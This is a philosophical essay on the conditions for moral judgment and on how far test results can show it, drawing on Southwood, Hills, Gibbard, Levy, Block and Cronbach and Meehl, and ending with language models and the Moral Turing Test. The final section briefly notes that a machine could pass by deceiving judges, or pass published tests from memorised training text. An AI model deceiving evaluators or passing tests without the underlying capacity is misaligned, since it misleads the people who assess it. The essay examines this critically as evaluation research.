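The woman who left her church can defend the rule against dancing without believing it. Someone else might believe his answers but have no idea what makes them right. Suppose two brothers, Ben and Daniel, both say it is wrong to read their sister's diary. When their father asks why, neither can say more than "it just is". Then their sister leaves the diary on the kitchen table with a note inviting the family to read it. Ben drops his objection, but Daniel still thinks reading it would be wrong. Ben had apparently noticed that his sister wanted to keep the diary private, although he couldn't put this into words. Daniel may have learned only to call reading diaries "wrong".

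Many people who make moral judgments can't explain them. Haidt described cases of "moral dumbfounding", in which people go on condemning an act after they have run out of reasons. According to *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), such people follow implicit norms, which they cannot state and which arguments seldom change. A subject's silence when asked "why?" therefore shows little, and it matters more whether he registers the reasons at all.

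### What the wrongness rests on

Nicholas Southwood argued in *Mind* in 2011 that moral and conventional judgments differ in their grounds. W. A. Edmundson, reviewing the paper for Jotwell, explains that Southwood rejected two more familiar views. On the Form View, moral judgments have a special logical form, such as being universal. On the Content View, they have a special subject, such as respect for persons. Southwood objects that a judgment can have the subject the Content View requires even when the person making it relies only on law or custom. For example, a shop assistant may think it wrong to insult customers, which is a matter of respect for persons. If his only ground is that people in his trade don't do it, he isn't making a moral judgment.

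On Southwood's Grounds View, a judgment is moral only if the grounds the person judging has in mind, or would give if pressed, do not depend on a social practice, except derivatively. For example, a British driver may think it wrong to drive on the right because she might kill someone. Her ground is the danger, which depends on a practice only derivatively, because the custom of driving on the left makes driving on the right dangerous. The grounds of a conventional judgment must include a social practice but may include other things.

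Two people can therefore give the same answers on different grounds. Suppose two girls say that pushing a child off a swing would be wrong at any school, even if all the teachers allowed it. One thinks so because the child could get hurt. The other thinks so because "in our family we don't push", a rule that she takes to apply at every school and that no teacher can suspend. Both judgments count as moral by Turiel's criterion judgments, but only the first girl's does on Southwood's view. To tell them apart, an interviewer would have to ask for the girls' reasons, or ask what they would think if their families had no such rule.

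The phrase "if pressed" causes some trouble, because a person's answer can depend on who presses her. Suppose a student believes that morality is just the customs of one's society. Her flatmate mocks a waiter's stammer, and she tells him it was wrong. If he pressed her, she would say that he had humiliated the man, but if her philosophy tutor did, she would say that her society disapproves of humiliating people. It would be odd to conclude from her answer to the tutor that she had made no moral judgment about her flatmate. Levy similarly objects that treating authority independence as the heart of morality begs the question against cultural relativists and people who base morality on God's commands.

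Southwood's condition is more plausible if it concerns the grounds people rely on when they judge an act rather than their theories about morality. On that reading, it may well be necessary for every moral judgment. It is not sufficient, because a child's non-moral reason for keeping away from a live socket has nothing to do with social practices either. Daniel, who seems to have no grounds at all, also meets the condition. Southwood deliberately says nothing about what would be sufficient.

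### Understanding why an act is wrong

Alison Hills has the most detailed account of what Daniel lacks. In *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement* (2015), she describes moral understanding as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why giving to charity is good judges that it is good because it helps people in great need. She can also, at least to some extent:

1. follow another person's explanation of why it is good;
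2. explain why in her own words;
3. conclude that giving is good from the information that it helps people in great need;
4. draw the corresponding conclusion about a similar case, such as giving time instead of money;
5. supply the right explanation when she hears that giving is good;
6. supply the right explanation in a similar case.

Knowing that an act is wrong requires none of these abilities. Hills thinks that people can also understand without knowing. Suppose a textbook is wrong about nearly everything else, but you read in it that Pol Pot was responsible for millions of deaths and conclude that he was evil. Your source is too unreliable to give you knowledge, but you may still understand why he was evil.

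Under Hills's definition, a person can understand why an act is wrong only if it is wrong. A slaveholder therefore cannot understand why it is wrong to help a runaway, because it isn't. If moral judgment required this kind of understanding, no mistaken judgment could be a moral judgment. But Hills also describes a belief-like state, a "ulief", that a person forms by grasping the reasons or trying to grasp them. A slaveholder who reasons that the runaway is someone's property, and that helping him is therefore theft, has made such an attempt. A more reasonable condition for moral judgment would be that the judge takes something to be the reason and can apply it in new cases.

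Ben seems to meet this condition, although he has only some of Hills's six abilities. He drew the right conclusion when the facts changed, but he could not have explained it. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* objects that Hills's conception of understanding is too narrow, partly because it cannot account for what people learn from their own experience. It proposes instead that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong. A nurse who has been a patient herself may see at once that a colleague's joke is humiliating, without being able to say why. Her colleague may be better at explaining himself, but that is no reason to deny that she has made a moral judgment.

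### Taking someone's word for it

In *Moral Testimony* (2013), Hills considers a person who wonders whether eating meat is permissible, asks a friend and trusts the answer. Suppose the friend tells him that eating meat is wrong but gives no reason. He now believes it is wrong, disagrees with people who say it is fine, and thinks he has done wrong when he eats a hamburger. But he can't explain why eating meat is wrong or work out whether the same reason applies to eating eggs.

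He nevertheless seems to have made a moral judgment. Hills describes people like him as forming moral judgments that rest entirely on someone else's. She also argues that we can understand a moral claim without access to the reasons for it. For example, we can understand the claim that a remark was unkind without knowing why it was. If she is right, a person need not grasp the reasons behind each moral judgment they make.

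Hills still thinks something is amiss when an adult defers in this way. In another of her examples, a seriously ill woman asks a friend to help her kill herself, and the friend asks his parish priest whether he may. If the priest rightly says yes, both men may know that helping her is permissible, but only the priest has responded to the reasons. The friend falls short of full virtue, and Hills thinks his act, though right, is not fully morally worthy. These are standards for judging and acting well, so a person can fail to meet them and still make a moral judgment. Julia Markovits rejects even the point about moral worth. A patient has good reason to take a medicine because her doctor recommends it, and Markovits thinks people can act well on moral testimony in much the same way.

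However, someone who takes every moral verdict on trust and can do nothing further with any of them seems to lack the capacity to make moral judgments. If his friend tells him that it was wrong to hit Tom, he has no idea whether it would be wrong to hit Harry until he asks her. If he does lack the capacity, his belief that eating meat is wrong is not a moral judgment, because making a moral judgment exercises that capacity. But another man could accept the same verdict from the same friend and be making a moral judgment, because he understands why many other acts are wrong.

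Most people who defer are like Peter, an example of Karen Jones's that Hills discusses. Peter is committed to opposing sexism but is bad at recognizing it. He can spot flagrant cases, and sometimes subtler ones when women explain them to him. Jones thinks he should take the women's word about the rest. Small children defer more than Peter does, and Hills accepts that people have to take some moral claims on trust before they can understand any.

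Erich Jones argues in *Could Testimony Be the Sole Source of Justification for Moral Belief?* (2025) that philosophers should take seriously the view that all justification for moral beliefs ultimately comes from testimony. Even if that view is correct, learners still have to apply what they have heard to cases that nobody has mentioned. So some grasp of reasons is probably necessary for the general capacity for moral judgment, although a person can make a particular moral judgment without knowing the reasons for it.

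### What harm is to its victim

Levy argues that the actions of many people with psychopathy have a thinner moral content because these people have little idea of what distress is like for a victim, though they may know that assault is wrong because it causes distress. On his account, an action's content depends on what the agent intends and on the facts the agent is aware of and considers potentially relevant. Most robbers know what terror is and disregard it, but a robber who knows only that people object to causing terror has not disregarded the reason that makes robbery so bad, because he never grasped it.

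Levy's other argument is about what it is to be a person. He thinks that killing or injuring people harms them in a special way because it interrupts their plans. Some offenders with psychopathy seem unable to imagine their own futures realistically, and so may not understand what it means to have plans. One talked of careers in surgery, architecture, flying and cooking, though he was qualified for none. Another said he felt no worse about the people he had harmed than about squashing a bug.

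Levy's conclusion is about blame. A man who only half understands terror may be less blameworthy for causing it and still think that causing it is wrong. Levy also allows that these offenders may fail to grasp only the wrongness that depends on distress, and may still grasp other parts of morality. Most people also understand many harms imperfectly. Someone who has never had children can judge that it is wrong to take a baby from its mother, although a parent might understand much better what the mother loses.

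A complete failure to appreciate harm would be more serious. If a man had learned that punching and stabbing are wrong but had no idea what they do to people, he could not work out that it is wrong to send a widow threatening letters. He could not apply reasons to new cases, at least where the reason is that someone suffers. So a full appreciation of harm is necessary for judging well, and perhaps for full responsibility. Some minimal appreciation may be necessary for the capacity to judge for oneself that harmful acts are morally wrong.

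Levy illustrates his argument by comparing the offender to an anthropologist who knows a community's rules but doesn't regard them as binding on her. The comparison conflates failing to understand suffering with failing to accept a rule. The anthropologist understands suffering as well as anyone, but she makes no moral judgment when she classifies an act as taboo because she doesn't accept the taboo. An offender might understand suffering poorly and still sincerely believe that causing it is wrong.

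### Accepting a norm and being in its grip

In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Gibbard distinguished accepting a norm from being in its grip. As Birch (2016) explains in *In the Grip of a Norm*, Gibbard thought that only humans accept norms, because acceptance depends on language, but that a dog can be in the grip of one. People are often in the grip of norms they have never noticed. *Reading Gibbard, Chap 4* (2010), a reader's notes on the book, gives the example of the distance people keep from one another in conversation.

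The woman who feels guilty about dancing is in the grip of a norm that she no longer accepts. *Morality and the Bearing of Apt Feelings on Wise Choices* (Nye 2022) describes a woman who feels obligated not to leave an abusive partner, although she is thoroughly convinced that morality doesn't require her to stay. Nye argues that she need not secretly hold both views, because she need not have the other tendencies that come with a conflicting judgment. She might not infer that other women in her position ought to stay, or think that she would deserve reproach for leaving. Being in the grip of a norm is therefore not sufficient for moral judgment.

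In *Concepts of Concepts as Normative* (2009), Gibbard recalls that in his book he called the state of mind that normative assertions express "accepting a system of norms", though he describes this as a first approximation. On this view, judging that hitting is wrong already involves accepting a norm against hitting, so endorsing the judgment is not a further condition for making it.

Sinnott-Armstrong (1993), in *Some Problems for Gibbard's Norm-Expressivism*, explains that Gibbard identified acceptance of a norm by two effects. People who accept a norm tend to avow it in free discussion, where others expect them to be consistent, and the discussion then influences what they do, think and feel. Sinnott-Armstrong objects that his own students avow extreme libertarianism or nihilism just to see whether they can defend it. He also says that, after discussing tax evasion, he could conclude that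 he was morally required to report his betting income, yet have no motivation to do so if he was sure that nobody would catch him and he wouldn't feel guilty.

The tax example reopens the dispute about motivation. The students raise a different difficulty, which it seems possible to resolve by asking them after class what they think. If endorsing a view means only holding it as one's own rather than for the sake of argument, then endorsement is necessary for every moral judgment. A person need not also reflect on the view and decide to stand by it. The girl at the preschool had probably never reflected on whether hitting was wrong, and a man can trust his friend about meat without thinking it over. Reflection is part of judging well, and perhaps of being fully responsible for one's views.

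Conduct doesn't always reveal which norm a person accepts. Milgram (1963) ordered people to give a victim what they believed were electric shocks. As Hills recounts, the shocks rose in steps of 15 volts, and 65% of the participants continued to 450 volts despite the victim's screams, though many hesitated and protested. Hills suggests that they believed both that it was acceptable to continue, because the experimenter seemed to think so, and that it was wrong, because they could hear the victim's screams. Gibbard's distinction allows another explanation, that they accepted only a norm against hurting people but were in the grip of a norm of doing as the person in charge says. On either account, someone who watched them press the switches could easily have misjudged what they thought about it.

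### Signs that a verdict is the subject's own

Asking people about their moral views can help show whether those views are their own. Hills cites a study by Karen Hussar and Paul Harris of children under ten who were vegetarians although their families ate meat. When asked why, the children tended to mention animal welfare, not taste or health. They also said they would condemn themselves for eating meat, as they would for other moral wrongs. Hills admits they may have picked up the view from someone outside the family. Even so, it seems to have become their own, because they had a reason for it, applied it to themselves, and kept to it when people they normally trusted disagreed.

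Another sign is that a person's verdict stays the same when irrelevant details change. A woman who condemns a landlord for keeping a tenant's deposit should do so whether the tenant is called Alan or Ahmed. However, which details are irrelevant depends partly on her own view. If she would openly defend treating Ahmed worse, her changed verdict may express a prejudiced moral view. If she is embarrassed when someone points out the change, the name probably influenced her without being part of her view.

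Stability alone is weak evidence, since someone who recites a rule also gives the same answer every time. A person with a view of her own should also revise it when she learns something that bears on her reasons, as Ben did when he saw the note. Haidt's dumbfounded participants seem to fail this test, because they kept condemning acts after the experimenter had answered their objections. But some of them may not have believed the answers, or may have objected to something they couldn't name. A person is in Daniel's position only if no change in the facts would change her view.

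Levy predicts that offenders with psychopathy will deny that some moral rules bind them, if researchers ask the right questions and remove any incentive to make a good impression. Such denials would be good evidence that the offenders had only been reporting other people's rules. The evidence wouldn't be conclusive, because a man may exempt himself on the ground that he is unusually important, which is a self-serving view but still a moral one. What matters is whether an offender will say "it was wrong of me", even if the thought doesn't make him behave any better.

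Willingness to dissent helps to distinguish a person's own view from one she adopts to please the people around her. She need not actually disagree with anyone, since she may live among people who share her opinions. And as Sinnott-Armstrong's students show, people can dissent energetically in defense of views they don't hold.

None of these signs is necessary for a single moral judgment. A timid, fickle hypocrite can judge one afternoon that his employer is treating a cleaner wrongly, even if someone talks him out of it by evening. But if a person never showed any of these signs on any subject, there would be little reason to think he had moral views of his own.

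### Whether the conditions are jointly sufficient

A verdict may not be moral even if the person who makes it uses moral words competently and sincerely, has grounds that do not rest on a social practice, can apply her reasons to new cases, and holds the verdict as her own. For example, a woman who meets these conditions may think that nobody should put ice in good red wine, because it dulls the taste. She can explain this, draws the same conclusion about cola, and makes an exception for cheap sweet wine. She also criticizes her own lapses and will tell everyone in a restaurant that they are mistaken. Her judgment is aesthetic, and as a competent speaker she would say so.

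Requiring her to judge the act *morally* wrong would exclude the case, but it would assume what the conditions were supposed to explain. Nye offers a more informative account, on which to judge an act morally wrong is to judge that it is, on balance, fitting for the person to feel obligated not to do it. He borrows Richard Brandt's description of this feeling as what you have when you see someone in trouble and feel you "just can't" leave. The wine lover presumably doesn't think other diners should feel anything like this about ice.

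Nye's proposal concerns a feeling before the act, whereas Gibbard's concerned guilt and resentment afterwards. Gibbard himself noticed that a person can do wrong without being to blame, as may be true of a mourner who lashes out at a friend offering condolences. Nye's change might also help with Nichols's objection that four-year-olds don't understand guilt, because a child could perhaps recognize the feeling that she "just can't" do something before she understands remorse. But Nye describes the feeling as tinged with guilt, so it isn't clear how much of the objection he avoids.

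With Nye's addition, the conditions are much closer to sufficient. If Patrick met all of them and was still unmoved, a generic internalist would deny that he made moral judgments. But that denial would have to rest on Patrick's lack of motivation alone, because the internalist could no longer say that Patrick was reporting Virginia's opinions or had failed to see the reasons for helping a refugee.

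## When a test result is evidence of moral judgment

Whatever conditions moral judgment turns out to have, a tester can observe only what people say and do. A sceptic might argue from this that testing for it is hopeless:

1. A test of moral judgment collects a finite number of answers.
2. Some process that involves no moral judgment could produce the same answers.
3. So passing the test does not guarantee that the subject makes moral judgments.
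4. So passing the test is no evidence that the subject makes moral judgments.

### Block's machine

Step 2 is easy to believe about a short interview, because a boy could read Turiel's expected answers off a card without thinking about hitting or pajamas. Answers to an hour of unexpected questions seem much harder to fake, but Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes a machine that could fake them.

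Block was discussing the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. He imagined programmers listing every conversation that could be typed in an hour and in which one side replies sensibly throughout. To keep the replies in character, they might choose the ones his Aunt Bertha would give. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After each later remark, it picks a conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types the next sentence. The machine would reply sensibly to anything, yet Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster".

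If someone asked the machine whether it is wrong to turn refugees back at the border, it would type Aunt Bertha's opinion. It would defend the opinion as she would, and withdraw it if it heard something that would change her mind. Aunt Bertha has a view about refugees, but it is hard to see how the machine could have one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* suggests that the machine might have some intelligence, since it processes information. But looking up a sentence about refugees is very different from judging how a country treats them. Similarly, a phrase book can pair "Where is the station?" with a correct reply without having an opinion about where the station is.

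Block argues that a machine like this only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. His argument therefore doesn't depend on whether the machine could ever exist, which one might doubt because of the number of strings it would need. He considers an estimate that there are about 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful twenty-word sentences, so an hour's conversation of a hundred sentences would require 10<sup>1500</sup> strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. His reasoning applies equally well to the claim that moral judgment simply is the ability to give the right answers, so step 3 is correct.

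Block's argument excludes some ways of producing answers but doesn't require any particular one, so it leaves open whether creatures who think differently from us can make moral judgments. He describes Martians who trade with us, enjoy our films and write for our journals, but whose minds work by quite different mechanisms, and he says it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent.

### From "not proof" to "not evidence"

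Step 4 doesn't follow from step 3. A positive pregnancy test is very good evidence of pregnancy, though it isn't proof. Passing a test of moral judgment could likewise make it more probable that the test-taker has the capacity, without proving it.

Another of Block's examples illustrates this, although he uses it for a different purpose. Jones plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once, and people think he is a genius until they find out that he has been copying each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other. Once they know this, his games are no evidence of his ability. But they were right to be impressed before, because hardly anyone who holds his own against two grandmasters does it this way.

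The philosopher James Moor defends the Turing test as an inductive test rather than a definition of thinking. Turing himself wrote in terms of chances, predicting that in about fifty years an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. *The Turing test as interactive proof* (2007) describes two attitudes among philosophers that it calls contradictory but well founded. They conventionally hold that the test is hopeless as a sufficient condition for intelligence, but they also feel that only orneriness could make anyone deny intelligence to a machine that really passed. A reasonable person can hold both views if passing is strong evidence of intelligence but not a guarantee.

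The size of Block's machine matters a great deal to step 4, though it made no difference to step 3. Nobody will ever interview a subject that stores 10<sup>1500</sup> strings, so the possibility of one hardly affects how often subjects without moral judgment pass. Simple imitations are a more serious worry. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program that imitated a psychiatrist, mostly by looking for key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might respond with a question about what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Block says that a version takes two hundred lines of code, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program in private. A tester therefore needs to know how often the sort of subject she is testing would pass by simple imitation.

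### How much a pass or a failure counts

The likelihood ratio of a result measures its strength as evidence. For a pass, it is the proportion of people with the capacity who pass, divided by the proportion of people without it who pass. To use it, one multiplies the odds that the subject had the capacity before the test:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

Suppose that 200 people take a test, that half of them can make moral judgments, and that 95 of those 100 pass. If 20 of the other 100 also pass, about 83% of the 115 passes come from people who can make moral judgments. But if 90 of the other 100 pass, only about 51% of the 185 passes do. In that second case, someone who already thought a subject had an even chance of having the capacity would learn almost nothing from a pass.

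| Invented figures, starting from a probability of 50% | 20% of those without the capacity pass | 90% of those without the capacity pass |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 4.75 | 1.06 |
| Probability of the capacity after a pass | 83% | 51% |
| Likelihood ratio of a failure | 0.06 | 0.5 |
| Probability of the capacity after a failure | 6% | 33% |

The probabilities after a failure come from the same 200 people. In the first case, 85 people fail, and 5 of them have the capacity. In the second, only 15 fail, and 5 of them have it. So failing can be fairly informative even when passing isn't, though few people will fail.

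The conclusion also depends on how probable the capacity seemed before the test. A sceptic who gave the subject a 10% chance of having it should raise that to about 35% after a pass of the first kind. Someone who started at 50% can therefore agree with the sceptic about how good the test is and still disagree about how likely the subject is to have the capacity.

Failing a test is evidence that someone lacks the capacity for moral judgment only if people who have it usually pass. The man who lost his speech after a stroke would fail almost any interview, whatever he thought about the nurse. In an extreme case, failing could be evidence that a subject has the capacity. Suppose 40% of people who can make moral judgments fail because the questions confuse them, while 90% of people who lack the capacity pass because they have memorized the answers. If equal numbers of each took the test, four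 out of five failures would come from people who can make moral judgments.

### The same test with different subjects

The figure for people without the capacity depends on who they are. Few four-year-olds have discussed whether all the teachers together could make hair-pulling acceptable, so a child with no grasp of the difference between hitting and wearing pajamas would probably get some of the answers wrong. A prisoner who hopes for release has a reason to work out which answers sound best, and a language model's training text may include many such interviews. Identical answers from the prisoner or the model are therefore weaker evidence than the child's. As Cronbach and Meehl (1955) argue in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, a psychologist doesn't validate a test, but only "a principle for making inferences" from it.

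Asking more questions makes it harder to pass a test by luck. A child who guesses at eight yes-or-no questions has one chance in 256 of getting them all right. But a child who has memorized the answers will get the eighth right as easily as the first. To rule out memory, the tester has to ask something the child couldn't have prepared for.

A pass can still be evidence of moral judgment when the subject was trained for the test. Parents spend years coaching their children to say that hitting is wrong, and many children presumably learn to make moral judgments partly in this way. Cronbach and Meehl discuss a similar problem with intelligence tests. If coaching improves both a pupil's score and her schoolwork, the test still measures her intellectual functioning, but if only her score improves, the test measures that functioning poorly. A tester can therefore check whether a coached subject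 also does better outside the test, for example when a quarrel breaks out over something he wasn't coached on.

When subjects might answer strategically, researchers can vary the instructions. Cronbach and Meehl mention studies in which people took the same test after being told either to be truthful or to make themselves look good to an employer. If offenders' moral answers differed greatly between the two instructions, that would show how much people can change their answers when they want to. Giving the same answers wouldn't show that the offenders were sincere, because they might have ignored the request for honesty.

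### The cry baby

A tester who suspects a particular imitation of moral judgment can look for a question that the imitation would get wrong. Leslie, Mallon and DiCorcia (2006) did this in *Transgressors, victims, and cry babies* to test what they call the "knee jerk" hypothesis, that young children simply condemn whatever makes somebody cry.

The hypothesis explains the usual answers to Turiel's questions well. Pulling someone's hair makes them cry, and it hurts just as much if the teacher allows it. Wearing pajamas to school doesn't make anyone cry, and if the teacher allows it, the child has no reason to expect the teacher to be upset. So a child who only reacted to distress could pass the interview without judging that anyone had done wrong. The same doubt applied to Blair's 1996 finding that autistic children pass.

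Leslie and his colleagues wrote a story in which a child cries though nobody has wronged him. James and Tammy each have a cookie, and James wants to eat both. The teacher says that anybody can eat their own cookie. Tammy eats hers, and James bursts into tears. A child who hears this story and condemns whatever makes someone cry should say that Tammy did something bad. In a second story, a girl cries because a boy takes his own turn on the swing.

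The researchers told these stories, along with ordinary ones about hair-pulling and pajamas, to 15 typically developing children aged four and five and 17 autistic children. The autistic children averaged about twelve and a half years old but had the vocabulary of much younger children, and none had passed both standard tests of understanding false beliefs. Neither group condemned Tammy as strongly as they condemned the girl who pulled another's hair. The difference was large even when the children had to suppose that the teacher had allowed hair-pulling too.

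The study is weaker evidence that the children distinguished morality from convention. On a scale from −1 for "not okay" to +1 for "okay", both groups averaged −0.41 for hair-pulling and 0 for wearing pajamas when the teacher had allowed them. But permission softened their answers about hair-pulling about as much as their answers about pajamas, whereas Turiel would expect it to make much more difference to pajamas. There were only two stories of each kind, and seven of the autistic children heard the second set.

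Suppose, using the invented figures, that 90 of the 100 children without the capacity pass the ordinary interview, 70 of them because they condemn whatever makes someone cry. Those 70 will condemn Tammy. If the researcher counts that as a failure, only 20 of the 100 still pass. As long as children with the capacity pass as often as before, a pass again raises the probability that a child has it from 50% to 83%, rather than to 51%.

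The study by Leslie and colleagues rules out one alternative explanation but leaves others, so their conclusion that the children were reasoning morally goes a little too far. A child who had only learned a list of forbidden acts could have given the same answers, because adults often scold children for pulling hair and hardly ever for eating their own cookies.

A follow-up makes this alternative harder to dismiss. Weisberg and Leslie, in *The Role of Victims' Emotions in Preschoolers' Moral Judgments*, asked 72 preschoolers about acts directed at characters who could or couldn't feel hurt, and who did or didn't cry. The children's judgments depended only on the kind of act. This is more evidence against the knee jerk hypothesis, but it is also what we would expect from children with a list of forbidden acts. A child who objects to hitting because it hurts should presumably mind less when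 the victim can't be hurt. In another of their studies, both crying and the kind of misdeed affected the judgments of 12 autistic children. So the autistic children in the first study may have been more responsive to tears than their answers about Tammy suggest, though both groups are too small for much confidence.

The sceptic can always describe another imitation that would handle the new question. He could say that the children's list includes an exception for cookies, or even that the child has Block's machine in her head. But each addition makes the imitation less likely to describe what real children do. A researcher could ask about a doorbell that gives the dog next door a stomach ache whenever anyone presses it. If a child says it would be wrong to press the bell for fun, even if the teachers allowed it, she can't have got the answer from a list of things adults have told her not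 to do.

### The missing criterion

Better questions don't remove a deeper objection. The likelihood ratio compares people who can make moral judgments with people who can't, so someone has to sort them into the two groups without using the test. Manufacturers can check a pregnancy test against scans and births, but no comparable check exists for moral judgment, and philosophers disagree about who belongs in which group.

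Suppose that 100 ordinary adults, 100 toddlers and 100 people like Patrick, who argue well about right and wrong but are never moved by their conclusions, take a test, and that 95 of the adults, 20 of the toddlers and 80 of the Patricks pass. An externalist and a generic internalist accept these results, and agree that the adults make moral judgments and the toddlers don't, but they classify the Patricks differently. The externalist groups them with the adults, so she finds that 175 of the 200 people with the capacity for moral judgment pass and 20 of the 100 without it, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 4.4. The internalist groups them with the toddlers, so he finds that 95 of the 100 people with the capacity pass and 100 of the 200 without it, which gives a ratio of 1.9. If both start out 50% confident that someone has the capacity, a pass should raise her confidence to about 81%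 and his to about 66%.

Researchers who use Turiel's task have mostly ignored this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Smetana wrote that the task's questions concern dimensions that psychologists "hypothesized" would separate moral from conventional rules, and adds that it is far from clear how they have defended this hypothesis. According to Sackris, the support has been partly circular, since philosophers cited Turiel's findings as evidence for ideas he had taken from philosophers. Sackris also counts about 1,670 citations since 2010 of Blair's study of offenders, 769 of them in articles containing the word "philosophy". Anyone who infers from that study that people with psychopathy don't really make moral judgments needs a test that has already been shown to detect moral judgment.

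### Validating a test without a criterion

Cronbach and Meehl wrote about this problem, which is common in psychology. Psychologists have tests for anxiety, although no scan or birth certificate shows how anxious a person is. In their example, a test's scores correlate at .45 with how tense a student's fraternity brothers think he is, and at .55 with how badly electric shocks disrupt his thinking. The scores also differ in the expected direction between groups of psychiatric patients. They barely correlate with social class or career aims, so the test is unlikely to be measuring academic ambition instead. None of these measures is the true standard of anxiety, but together they support the claim that the test measures it. Cronbach and Meehl call the system of laws that connects an attribute with other attributes and with observations a "nomological network".

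A test can become more trustworthy than the standard its makers began with. People first judged temperature by touch. Mercury expanded in things that felt hot, but observers agreed more about the mercury than about the feeling, and measuring with it revealed simpler laws. Physicists eventually explained why it expands. Today, if a bath feels cool but the thermometer reads 45°C, we trust the thermometer.

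Psychologists could build a similar network for moral judgment. They could test whether children who say that hitting is wrong even with permission also stop judging it wrong when they learn that it was part of an agreed game, blame themselves when they hit someone, and object when a popular child hits someone. The measures should differ as much as possible, since a child who has memorized the right answers might pass three interviews as easily as one. If these responses occurred together in most children, and vocabulary or a wish to please adults could not alone explain the pattern, it would be unreasonable to insist that nobody knew whether the interview had anything to do with moral judgment.

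So a test can be validated without a perfect criterion, but researchers have to do the validation. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few of them follow Cronbach and Meehl's recommendations, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown. Failed predictions are also hard to interpret. If children who pass the interview did not blame themselves for hitting, the fault might lie in the interview, in the theory that connects moral judgment with guilt, or in the experiment.

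Cronbach and Meehl recognized a more serious limit. In their example, A uses "aggressiveness" to mean openly attacking people, while B also counts repressed hostility, so evidence that convinces B that a test measures aggressiveness may convince A that it doesn't. Similarly, if people's answers about right and wrong were unconnected to what moved them to act, a generic internalist would conclude that the test was bad, whereas an externalist might conclude that many of the people tested were like Patrick.

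People who disagreed about what heat was could use the same thermometer because they agreed that boiling water was hotter than ice. Similarly, internalists and externalists agree about whether most ordinary adults make moral judgments, and they could agree about many children. Both sides could therefore use a network of measures to learn which interviews work well with those subjects. They couldn't use it to settle whether Patrick makes moral judgments, because each side would build a different network around him.

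### Whether a natural kind would supply the criterion

If moral judgment were a natural kind, scientists might discover what its instances have in common and classify Patrick accordingly, whatever philosophers expected. Block likewise uses Putnam's account of natural kinds to defend his verdict that the machine isn't intelligent.

This would be a better answer than a network of correlations, because it would give everybody a reason to revise their theories. For now it is little more than a hope. The natural-kind defence of Turiel's questions depends on a clustering of answers that later studies have put in doubt. Psychologists might also find two clusters instead of one. The first could consist of competent, reasoned verdicts about how people treat one another, and the second of such verdicts together with guilt and motivation. Patrick would belong to the first but not the second. Finding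 both clusters wouldn't settle which of them is moral judgment, just as the discovery that "jade" was two different kinds of stone didn't settle which of them jewellers should go on calling jade.

A kind that scientists had identified from human samples might also not be useful for other subjects. One of Block's imagined objectors says that a system unlike us might lack intelligence but have "shmintelligence", and asks why intelligence should be any better. If Martians condemned cruelty for good reasons, but through processes that no human brain contains, it would be strange to deny that they made moral judgments just because psychologists had defined the kind by studying people.

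### Reporting results relative to a theory

A tester can avoid much of the difficulty by stating which theory she assumes. With the figures for the three groups, she could report that a pass raises the probability from 50% to 81% if moral judgment requires only competence and sincerity, and to 66% if it also requires motivation. Cronbach and Meehl similarly wanted test manuals to state what attribute the author had in mind and how well the evidence supported that interpretation. They held that anyone who rejects the author's theory must validate the test for himself.

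This reply achieves its aim. The percentages no longer depend on a sorting that half the readers reject, and readers can see what would change if the theory were wrong. But a judge or parent who asks whether someone makes moral judgments gets a conditional answer. To remove the condition, they would need an argument for one of the theories, and more results from the same test won't provide it.

In many cases the condition makes no practical difference. If a nurse objects to a colleague's cruelty to a patient, explains what is wrong with it and risks her job to stop it, neither an internalist nor an externalist has any reason to doubt that she thinks the cruelty is wrong. Some failures are equally uncontroversial. If a man calls any act wrong when the interviewer describes it sternly and all right when she describes it cheerfully, his answers give no reason to think he is making moral judgments.

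## Language models that pass moral tests

A language model can object to a nurse's cruelty and explain why it is wrong, but the model has no job to risk by objecting. It is a program that takes in text and calculates how likely each possible next word is. Its developers first train it to predict an enormous amount of human writing, then to produce answers that people or other models rate highly.

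The text that language models are trained on includes sermons, advice columns, court judgments and philosophy papers, so a model learns which acts people condemn and how they argue about them. It also includes the tests themselves. Kohlberg's story about the stolen drug and the trolley problem have been in print for decades, along with much commentary on the possible answers. Later training rewards answers that sound morally sensible, however the model arrived at them. A model that made no moral judgments would therefore have a good chance of passing a published test, and the likelihood ratio of a pass could be close to 1.

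This doesn't show that models make no moral judgments, just as coaching by parents doesn't show that children make none. Models also have some advantages as research subjects, because a researcher can ask a model the same question a hundred times in separate conversations, change a single word, or switch off part of the model and see which verdicts change.

### The Moral Turing Test

In 2000 Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a Turing test for morality. Judges would try to tell a machine's moral discourse from a person's, and if they couldn't, the machine would count as morally intelligent on some definitions. But judges might recognize a machine because its answers were better than a person's. The philosophers therefore suggested a comparative version, in which judges decide which answers are more moral and the machine passes if it does at least as well as the person.

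Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz objected in 2016 that imitation is the wrong standard, because a machine could pass by deceiving the judges or by reasoning badly in a way that looks human. They thought designers should build systems whose reasoning others can inspect and verify. Their objection is strong if passing is supposed to prove that a machine reasons morally, but weaker if passing is only evidence. Their alternative is hard to apply to language models, because developers don't specify the steps a model should take to reach a verdict.

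Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, ran simplified forms of both versions on GPT-4, a leading model at the time. They took ten misdeeds from an earlier study in which Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl asked prisoners to sort such acts. Five were moral violations, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and five were conventional violations, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. They asked 68 philosophy undergraduates and GPT-4 why each act was or wasn't wrong. They then paired the best student answer about each act with GPT-4's first answer and showed the pairs to 286 American adults, who did not know that a computer had written any of the answers.

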